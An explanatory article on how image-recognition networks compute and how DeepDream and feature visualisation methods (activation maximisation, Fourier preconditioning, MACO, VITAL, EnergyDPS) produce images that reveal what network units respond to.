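# DeepDream, feature visualisation and the strange patterns that vision networks respond to

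## What a vision network computes

DeepDream and feature visualisation are techniques for making pictures with an image-recognition network. Such a network normally takes in a photograph and outputs a guess at what it shows. Both techniques leave the network unchanged and alter the picture a little at a time until some chosen part of the network responds strongly. DeepDream, introduced in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), starts from an existing photograph and amplifies whatever the network already responds to in it, so dogs' heads and eyes appear in clouds. Feature visualisation usually starts from random noise and targets one small part of the network, in the hope that the finished picture will show what that part detects. Without any constraint on the image, this procedure tends to produce something like television static, which also makes the chosen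 part respond strongly. Understanding these results requires some idea of what the network calculates.

### From pixels to channels

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Much of the work on optimised images uses GoogLeNet, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for an annual image-recognition contest and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Its architecture was codenamed Inception, hence the title of the Google post. GoogLeNet takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and everything it then does is arithmetic on that list.

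The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Course notes from the University of Pisa write the sum for one patch as

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b

where the x's are the nine pixels, the w's the nine weights and b the bias. Suppose each row of the filter holds the weights −1, 0 and 1, and the bias is zero. On an evenly lit wall the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where a dark area of brightness 0.1 on the left meets a bright area of 0.9 on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. This filter responds to vertical edges. GoogLeNet then replaces any negative sum with zero, a step that goes by the name of rectification.

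The filter slides across the whole image with the same weights at every position, so it responds to an edge in the top left corner exactly as it does to one in the bottom right. This produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, that maps where the pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer applies many filters to the same input, and each filter produces its own channel, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains. Each filter in the next layer spans all of these channels, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner.

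GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 filters, each seven pixels wide, which move two pixels at a time and so halve the grid. Further on, pooling steps keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halve it again. As the grid gets coarser the channels become more numerous:

| Point in GoogLeNet | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
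| Module 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| Module 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| Module 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Output | 1 × 1 | 1,000 |

A unit is any element of the network with a measurable response. It may be a single neuron, which is one filter at one position, or a whole channel, which is the same filter at every position. Module 4a has 512 channels, each with 14 × 14 neurons, for a total of 100,352 neurons. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

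Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a vision network's early layers as responding to edges and corners, its middle layers to shapes or components such as a door or a leaf, and its last few layers to entire buildings or trees. The network learns this progression during training, without engineers specifying it.

### How training sets the weights

Most of the networks in this literature learned from the subset of ImageNet used in its annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the object in question. The version in use from 2012 has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The team checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling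 errors. The choice of classes is lopsided, with 120 given to breeds of dog. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with photographs of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which the contest counts as separate classes. A network that has to tell such similar breeds apart needs many units for fur, ears and muzzles.

Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. The label does not mark which pixels show the labelled object, so training rewards any pattern that helps predict the class, even if it is not part of the object.

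The network's last layer produces one score per class, called the logit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, treats the logit as the evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the other two logits fall to −1 and −2, the probability of the leading class rises to 0.94, although the evidence for it has not changed. People who optimise images for a class therefore usually maximise its logit.

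Training compares the network's probabilities with the correct label, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the correct label more or less probable, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes it more probable. After many repetitions, training ends and the weights stay fixed. DeepDream and feature visualisation work on this trained network.

### Vision transformers

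A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a network built from such filters can combine information from opposite corners of an image only after many layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped convolution and applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, directly to images. Its vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, typically 16 pixels on a side. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch token. It then adds a second vector encoding the square's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The network adds one more token, the class token, which does not correspond to any square and collects information from the whole image.

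The tokens exchange information by attention. For each token, the network compares a vector derived from it with a vector derived from every token in the image to produce a list of scores. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the token receives a mixture of information from all the tokens in those proportions. A patch of sky can therefore take in information from a dog at the far side of the picture in the first layer. Between rounds of attention, a small network processes each token separately. One element of this network, or one entry in a token's vector, can serve as a unit, as a channel does in GoogLeNet. The architecture does not require a patch token to keep representing its own square after a few rounds.

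Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network on labelled images, but many later vision transformers learn without labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, DINO, which uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The method cuts two large crops and several small ones from each image. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The student must therefore give much the same output for a dog's ear as the teacher gives for most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Caron and colleagues found that the attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects, more clearly than in transformers trained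 with labels.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach in *DINOv3*, training a model with 6.7 billion weights on 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. Other encoders learn from captions. CLIP, one of the encoders compared in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), was trained on some 400 million pairs of images and texts to bring each image's vector close to that of its own text and away from the others. DINOv3 is trained without a list of classes, so it has no class logit to maximise, but the activation of any of its internal units can still be maximised.

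### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training works out how the network's output would change if a weight changed. The same calculus can work out how a unit's activation would change if a pixel changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) note that this is the method used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image varies. The gradient with respect to the pixels has one entry for every number in the image, giving the rate at which the chosen activation rises as that number rises. The activation would therefore increase if the image were brightened slightly where the entry is positive or darkened slightly where it is negative.

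Take one unit with three inputs. Its weights are 2, −3 and 0.5 and its bias is 0.4. The three pixels have the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the activation is

2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.3

For a unit as simple as this the gradient is just the weights: (2, −3, 0.5). Now move each pixel by a tenth of its entry. The first rises by 0.2 to 0.7, the second falls by 0.3 to 0.1, and the third rises by 0.05 to 0.25. The new activation is

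2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.625

which is more than five times the old one. The direction matters as much as the size of the step. A step of the same overall length that brightened all three pixels equally would have lowered the activation to about 0.2. There is also a catch. Had the second pixel started at 0.6, the sum would have been −0.3, rectification would have turned it into zero, and the gradient would have been zero as well, with no hint of which way to go.

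In a deep network the gradient depends on the current image, so it is no longer a fixed set of weights. Software calculates it by backpropagation, working back from the chosen unit through the layers to the pixels and multiplying the rates of change. Simonyan and colleagues in effect replace a highly nonlinear function with a straight line that touches it at one point, so the approximation holds only near the current image. The usual routine is therefore to change the image slightly along the gradient, recalculate the gradient and repeat. This is called activation maximisation, and Simonyan and colleagues trace it to work by Erhan and others in 2009.

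Simonyan and colleagues also had some evidence that the gradient carries information about what is in a picture. They took the pixels with the largest gradients for a class, used colour to extend the marked area, and drew a box around it to guess where the object was. In the contest's 2013 localisation task, this failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, but their network had learned only from image labels, without any object locations.

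GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 numbers, and their contributions to an activation add up. Changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice can therefore change the activation a lot, whereas changing only three pixels has little effect unless the changes are visible.

### Where the views divide

A feature is a property of images that a network represents, such as a curved edge or the texture of fur. It may correspond to a single unit or to a direction, which is a particular mixture of activations across many units. On one account, called superposition, networks store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers can find out what a unit responds to without optimisation by running a large collection of photographs through the network and picking out the ones that activate the unit most, which are called its dataset examples.

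An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. One way to make one is to adjust the pixels in a few tiny steps along the gradient of a wrong class. Pareidolia is the human habit of seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none, like a face in a cloud or an electrical socket. DeepDream pictures invite comparison with pareidolia, though it is a separate question whether the comparison holds for the network as well as for the viewer.

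An image optimised for a network may show what the network has learned, including its mistakes. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the optimised images exposed a flaw that an accuracy score could easily have hidden. But the optimiser searches among all possible arrangements of pixels, hardly any of which resemble a photograph, and a unit's response to unnatural images may be a poor guide to its response to photographs. The images also need constraints to make them legible, and *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that with the strongest of these, a separately learned model of what real images look like, it can be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

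The other dispute is about why images that look meaningless to people can activate a network so strongly. The patterns in them may be real evidence, regularities that predict the class in ordinary photographs but that people do not use, or they may be by-products of the network's arithmetic. *Feature Visualization* leans towards the second explanation for at least part of the effect, because strides and pooling leave a checkerboard in the gradient that builds up in the image. However, the article says that its authors do not fully understand why the patterns form. Each explanation may be true of some patterns, but their predictions differ. Patterns that are real evidence should help to classify unaltered photographs, while a checkerboard caused by strides and pooling should fade in a network built without them.

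## How DeepDream and feature visualisation make their images

DeepDream and feature visualisation both use activation maximisation. Most work on this technique has tried to keep the picture from turning into noise, and the method a researcher chooses to do this affects what people can learn from the finished picture.

### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the term activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. To find out what a unit in the second or third layer of a network computes, they searched all possible images of a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) for the one that activates the unit most. They chose this over looking up the training images that activate the unit most because they had no good way of deciding how many of those images to keep, or which part of each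 was responsible. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the weighted sum in a first-layer unit, so without a limit on the norm the search would never end. With the limit, the solution for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter.

Erhan and colleagues used small networks, some trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started with random pixels, followed the gradient of a unit's activation, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. They repeated this from nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks.

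In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, to their knowledge the first time anyone had done so. They maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the logit of the chosen class for the image x, ‖x‖ is the norm of the image and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The search started from a blank image, and they added the average training image to the result. The penalty limits contrast but has little hold over the pattern. For a single unit that just takes a weighted sum with weights w, the best image is w/2λ, so a larger λ makes the image fainter without making it any smoother. Simonyan and colleagues also tried to maximise the softmax probability of the class and got poorer pictures, which they put down to the influence of the rival classes. *Feature Visualization* raises another possibility, that it is just harder to optimise through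 the softmax function.

By 2015 several groups were looking for ways to make the pictures more recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new forms of regularisation, which are constraints that steer the image away from noise. In the Google post of 18 June that year, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for particular classes and also introduced DeepDream, which sets no target beyond the choice of layer. Google then released the code. Users of Google Research's *DeepDream* could supply their own image, choose the layers, number of iterations and amount of zoom, and plug in a different network.

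### The update rule and the choice of target

All of these methods repeat one line:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation to raise, ∇a(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) runs this update for 1,000 steps per picture.

The function a(x) can be almost anything that the network computes. Write h[i, j, z] for the activation of channel z at row i and column j of some layer. The usual targets are then:

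| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | h[i, j, z] |
| One channel | the sum of h[i, j, z] over all positions |
| One class | the logit of that class |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | the sum of h[i, j, z]² over all positions and channels |

A neuron depends on only part of the image, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and the finished picture has one pattern in one place. A channel has neurons at every position that all contribute to the sum, so the pattern tends to repeat across the frame. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* target a channel. Vision transformers have no channels in the same sense, but Zhu and Cangelosi create a similar target by picking one entry of the token vector and combining its values over all the tokens.

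This kind of search normally produces one extreme example per unit, even if the unit responds to several kinds of image. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images at once and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program measures how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds together, and it lowers the score if two images have similar measurements. The extra images can reveal responses that the first one missed, but they can also acquire irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, merely because the term rewards differences.

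### DeepDream step by step

Google's released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, runs on the Caffe software library. Its default target is the output of module 4c, in the middle of GoogLeNet. One step of the program goes as follows.

1. It shifts the image horizontally and vertically by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction, and wraps the overhanging strip round to the opposite edge. This is the jitter.
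2. It runs the shifted image through the network as far as the chosen layer and records every activation there.
3. It sets the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves. The derivative of ½h² is h, so this amounts to maximising half the sum of the squared activations.
4. It carries this gradient back to the pixels by backpropagation.
5. It divides the gradient by its own average size, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the image. The average pixel value therefore changes by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, however large or small the raw gradient was.
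6. It shifts the image back and cuts off any values outside the permitted range.

The squares in step 3 matter because they make stronger activations grow by more at each step. Take two channels, each reduced to one filter at one position, and leave out rectification. The filters w₁ and w₂ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and changing the image along one doesn't affect the other's activation. On the starting photograph, the first activation, a₁, is 2 and the second, a₂, is 1. The gradient of ½(a₁² + a₂²) is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, so a step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of a₁ to the first activation and a tenth of a₂ to the second, multiplying both by 1.1. After ten steps they are 2 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.19 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59, and the gap between them has grown from 1 to about 2.59.

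Under a plain sum, a₁ + a₂, the gradient is w₁ + w₂ regardless of the current activations. Every step adds 0.1 to both, so after ten steps they reach 3 and 2, and the gap is still 1. A third channel that starts at zero would also rise to 1 under the plain sum, but under the sum of squares it stays at zero, because 1.1 times zero is zero. This is why a DeepDream picture depends on the photograph. Patterns the layer already responds to grow in proportion to the strength of that response, and other patterns do not appear. In a real network, however, the filters overlap, so a channel that is inactive at first can become active once the other patterns have changed the image.

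Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird activates bird-like patterns, the step makes the cloud more like a bird, and the response is stronger on the next pass.

The algorithm has some obvious faults when it is run at a single image size. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial with a minimal version of the code, starts with one hundred such steps, then lists the faults in the output, which is noisy and low in resolution, with patterns that all seem to be on the same scale. This last fault arises because a unit covers a fixed number of pixels, so it can only produce patterns of about that size.

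The remedy is to work through several versions of the photograph, called octaves, from small to large. The notebook's defaults are four octaves, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before, with ten steps at each. For a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, the widths are about 364, 510, 714 and 1,000. A dog's head that appears 100 pixels wide in the smallest version ends up about 274 pixels wide in the final one, and the later passes fill it with finer patterns. Enlarging a picture blurs it, so the program described in RStudio's *Deep Dream* puts the lost detail back after each enlargement. It finds this detail by shrinking the original photograph, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original at that size.

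The settings are largely a matter of taste. Keras' *Deep Dream* uses three octaves with 20 iterations and targets four layers at once, with weights from 1 for the earliest to 2.5 for the latest. It suggests in its comments that users change these numbers to get new effects.

Mordvintsev and colleagues fed each output back in as the next input, enlarging it a little each time, which gives an endless sequence of new images. After enough rounds, there can be hardly anything left of the first photograph. They also ran the procedure starting from random noise instead of a photograph.

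### Why dogs, and why strokes or whole animals

Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the animals to their network's training data, which was mostly pictures of animals. Russakovsky and colleagues report that dogs fill 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the network needs units that can tell the breeds apart. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) visualises the three channels in a late layer of one ImageNet network that mattered most for a class of dog, and the pictures suggest that these channels detect legs, ears and fur of a specific colour. With many such channels in a layer, a patch of cloud has a good chance of activating some of them slightly, and the squared target then amplifies those responses.

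The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues made some of their pictures by starting from noise and using a network with the same architecture that had been trained on photographs of places. These pictures were full of buildings, which must have come from the network because noise contains none. When the process starts from a photograph, the shapes in it also affect the result. The team found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

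The choice of layer determines whether the picture fills with strokes or whole animals. A neuron in GoogLeNet's first layer depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, so the search can only sharpen an edge or a spot of colour within that patch, however long it continues. Later neurons combine the outputs of many earlier ones over a wider area. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, lower layers produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while higher layers produce complex features or entire objects.

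Zhu and Cangelosi describe a finer sequence for MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Its early layers produced edges and fine textures, the middle ones honeycombs, grids and spirals, and the later ones fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. They also looked at the first five layers of a vision transformer, where the patterns changed from dots and stripes to more complex arrangements that extended across the image. They described the images by eye and did not check their descriptions against the units' responses to photographs.

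### Static, and how to suppress it

DeepDream has the advantage of starting from a photograph and taking only a few dozen steps. A longer search that starts from noise, with no constraint on the image, gives a much worse picture. *Feature Visualization* shows the results for GoogLeNet at several step sizes, all of which produced high-frequency noise, in which brightness and colour change abruptly from one pixel to the next. After a long enough search, some of what the unit detects in photographs also becomes visible, but the noise dominates. Mordvintsev and colleagues had the same trouble generating images of bananas from noise until they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. The cause of the noise is in dispute, although strides and pooling probably contribute.

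One family of remedies penalises high frequencies directly. Total variation, for instance, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search then maximises the activation minus some multiple of that total. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total of 1.8, while the same values in the order 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 have a total of 0.6. The penalty is therefore smaller for the second row, but it still discourages clean edges like this one, because a uniform row has a total of 0. Blurring the image after each step also weakens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, is a partial improvement.

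With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that raise the activation despite these changes can build up. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel turns every light square dark, so the gains from one step tend to cancel those from another. An eye can build up because it still looks like an eye after the same shift. *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations help a lot, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

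Learned priors restrict the image most, using a second network that has already learned what real images look like. In one version, this network is a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. This makes static nearly impossible, because the generator has never learned to produce it.

*Feature Visualization* relies mainly on transformations, combined with a change of coordinates to a decorrelated space. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to stripes one pixel wide. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, which means that neighbouring pixels are correlated. The program stores one number for each wave, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images, and adjusts those numbers at each step. It does something similar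 for colour, since the red, green and blue values in photographs also rise and fall together.

Suppose a wave in the image has strength c = sz, where z is the stored number and the scale s is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one. If the activation rises at the same rate g with the strength of either wave, a gradient step of size η changes z by ηsg and c by ηs²g, so the broad wave grows a hundred times as fast as the fine one. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each number according to its recent gradients, and with Adam the ratio would be closer to ten.

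This technique is called preconditioning. In principle it changes only the path the search takes, not which images score best, so a long enough search might still end in noise. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different result. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search is slow and had not finished. But preconditioning did seem to reduce the noise when every other constraint was switched off.

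The full recipe for the 2017 pictures was 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program

- padded the image by 16 pixels
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels
- scaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels
- cropped the padding away.

### What a prior adds to the picture

The constraints range from none, which yields adversarial patterns, to allowing only real photographs, which amounts to looking up dataset examples. A stronger prior gives a more realistic image but makes it less clear whether a given detail came from the network or the prior. If a generator produces a whole bird for some unit, the unit may respond to whole birds, or it may respond only to beaks and the generator may be unable to draw a beak without the bird. Weaker constraints reduce this doubt. The arms on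 Google's dumbbells are informative about the network because a rule that neighbouring pixels must correlate could not have supplied them.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe regularised feature visualisation in terms of probability. Let s(x) be the activation, R(x) the penalty and λ the penalty's weight. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which images are likely, even if someone chose it only to make the image tidier. If a total variation penalty gives a smooth image, the smoothness may come from the unit or from the penalty.

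They also object that, even if the assumption is a good one, the single most probable image can be quite untypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet a real run will have around 600 heads and essentially never 1,000. The same problem can arise with an image made up of more than a hundred thousand numbers, so the most probable image may look unlike anything the unit normally receives.

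### Fixing the frequencies

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on many of its successors. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations are applied. They used the recipe to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, and compared the average strength of each frequency with that in the ImageNet photographs. The optimised pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies. Pictures from VGG, an older convolutional network, did not have this excess.

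Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, became a standard point of comparison. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average in natural images and optimises only the phases. Fel and colleagues justify this with psychophysical experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise. It also reduces the necessary transformations to two, a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average and a little random noise.

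To evaluate MACO, researchers made 500 class pictures for each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifier VGG16 assigned 90% of MACO's pictures from ResNetV2 to the intended class, compared with 20% for the 2017 method. For pictures made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. The researchers also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class unit more. People predicted better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method, which gave no significant improvement over having no pictures.

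The same study found a trade-off between realism and the strength of the network's response. Removing the random crops raised the logit that MACO reached on one network from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures became less similar to real photographs of the class. The fixed magnitudes are also a limitation, since every MACO picture contains the same amount of fine detail whether the unit responds to wire mesh or to fog. Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may have to depart from the natural frequencies to show some of what a network relies on.

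### Matching the activations of real images

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, optimises an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real images, rather than maximising them. For a class, the reference images are a random selection of its photographs, and for an internal unit they are the photograph crops that activate it most. The program records the activations of each channel in a few layers, sorts them by size and averages the sorted lists over the reference images. It then changes the new image until its own sorted lists match these averages.

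Suppose that a channel has four positions and that its sorted activations on the reference images average 0, 0, 1 and 7, which is a strong response in one place. A picture that repeats the same motif everywhere might give 5, 5, 5 and 5. It would score very well under activation maximisation, because its activations sum to 20 rather than 8. Under VITAL, its mean squared error is 17.5, so the search moves away from it. A picture with activations of 7, 0, 1 and 0 has no error, because sorting discards the positions. For the same reason, the matching does little to put the parts of an object in the right places. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the methods they compare it with, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

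Matching activations could also copy features irrelevant to the unit. For example, many photographs of birds may include grass, which activates its own channels even though a unit for beaks doesn't use it. For internal units, VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, the encoder trained on captions, to classify the pictures because it had played no part in making them. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP's top-ranked class was correct, with real photographs for comparison.

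| Network under study | Real photographs | 2017 Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

The lead is large, but MACO's scores are hard to reconcile with those published by Fel and colleagues. In this comparison ResNet50 itself recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made from it, whereas in the earlier study other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the pictures made from ResNetV2. Some of the gap may be due to the set-up, because the two studies used different networks and image sizes. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224. Oddly, CLIP also recognised VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 more often than real photographs. A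 high score seems to show that a picture looks typical of its class, not that it accurately shows what the network uses.

A study with 58 people also favoured VITAL. Participants rated how well class pictures fitted a given word, compared pictures of internal units with crops that strongly activate those units, and described other pictures in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class, which is the most convincing result because the task gave no hint of the answer. The comparison with crops is weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its pictures of internal units from such crops and would be expected to produce a resemblance.

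VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture of a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. A picture of an internal unit takes two to three minutes.

### Steering a diffusion model

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, brings back the learned prior in a stronger form. A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic image remains. At each step EnergyDPS takes the model's current estimate of the finished image, calculates how strongly it would activate the chosen feature, and nudges the image in the direction that raises the activation. The aim is to draw images from the distribution

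q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image according to the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β sets the strength of the steering. With β at zero, the result is an ordinary sample from the diffusion model. With β at 1, an image that the model rates a million times less probable than another needs an activation about 13.8 higher to come up equally often. Static is improbable enough to drop out, unless the feature responds to it enormously. And because the method draws samples and does not climb to a peak, several runs give several different images, with no need for a term that rewards diversity.

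Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional model from the DINOv3 family. Their targets were features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than single channels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The team compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator until its pictures activate the target. A prompt can only steer the generator towards things that the text interface can express, and many internal features may have no such description.

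For 100 randomly chosen features, they tuned the three methods to reach similar activations and scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality. On the first, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On the second, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set conveyed a common meaning, without knowing which method had made them. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions of the EnergyDPS pictures also agreed with one another slightly more than their descriptions of the others.

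These tests don't resolve the old problem of learned priors. A diffusion model produces good-looking images whatever the feature is, so it was likely to do well on image quality. The raters judged whether four pictures had something in common, but nobody checked whether their descriptions predicted the feature's response to new photographs. Matching the activations does at least rule out attractive pictures that don't activate the feature.

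EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. For example, if a feature responds more strongly to some kind of static than to any photograph, the prior makes this hard to discover.

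## The view that the images show what a network has learned

Photographs are a poor guide to what makes a unit respond. If the fifty photographs that activate a unit most all show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird, the branch or the blurred leaves behind them. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation can separate what causes an activation from what merely appears with the cause.

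The optimiser follows the gradient of the unit's activation, so it should add only what increases that activation. Suppose the activation is 2w + 0r, where w is the amount of wheel in the image and r is the amount of road. Wheels usually stand on roads, so the unit's dataset examples will be full of both. But adding road leaves the activation unchanged, so the optimised image should contain wheels without a road. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the strong claim that everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more.

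This view is a little too strong, because the constraints on the search also shape the picture. An optimised image is good evidence that a pattern would activate the unit if it appeared, but it doesn't establish that the pattern is what usually activates the unit in photographs. Olah and colleagues use dataset examples for that, and they consider the two together a strong argument.

### Arms on dumbbells and fur on a spoon

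Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to use optimised images to check what a network had learned. A network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour and angle don't matter, and an optimised image can help to show whether it has. They found a fault this way when their optimised images of dumbbells included muscular arms. An arm only accompanies a dumbbell, but arm-like patterns had apparently come to raise the network's dumbbell score. Photographs of people lifting weights could not have revealed this, because they would score well whether or not the arm contributed.

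The team's explanation was a guess, however. They could have tested it by counting the training photographs that showed a dumbbell on its own, or by checking whether painting out the arm lowered the score, but they reported neither.

A single optimised image can also mislead, as *Feature Visualization* shows with unit 143 in module 4a of GoogLeNet. The ordinary optimised image has two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so the unit appears to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimisation also rewards differences between images, some of the results have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. All of them have the texture of fur, which suggests that the unit responds to that texture. The dataset examples broadly confirm this, and one of them is a spoon close enough to dog fur in texture and colour to activate the unit.

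The eyes in the first picture may well have helped activate the unit, but they were not necessary, and one extreme example cannot show which parts a unit can do without. For a unit in module 5a, the same technique produced several kinds of ball.

### Seven arguments about curves

In 2020 a group at OpenAI began Circuits, a series of articles that tried to explain GoogLeNet (which the articles call InceptionV1) unit by unit. *Zoom In* opened the series with three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features that people can understand, each corresponding to a direction in a layer's activations. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, small parts of the network that carry out an understandable calculation. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

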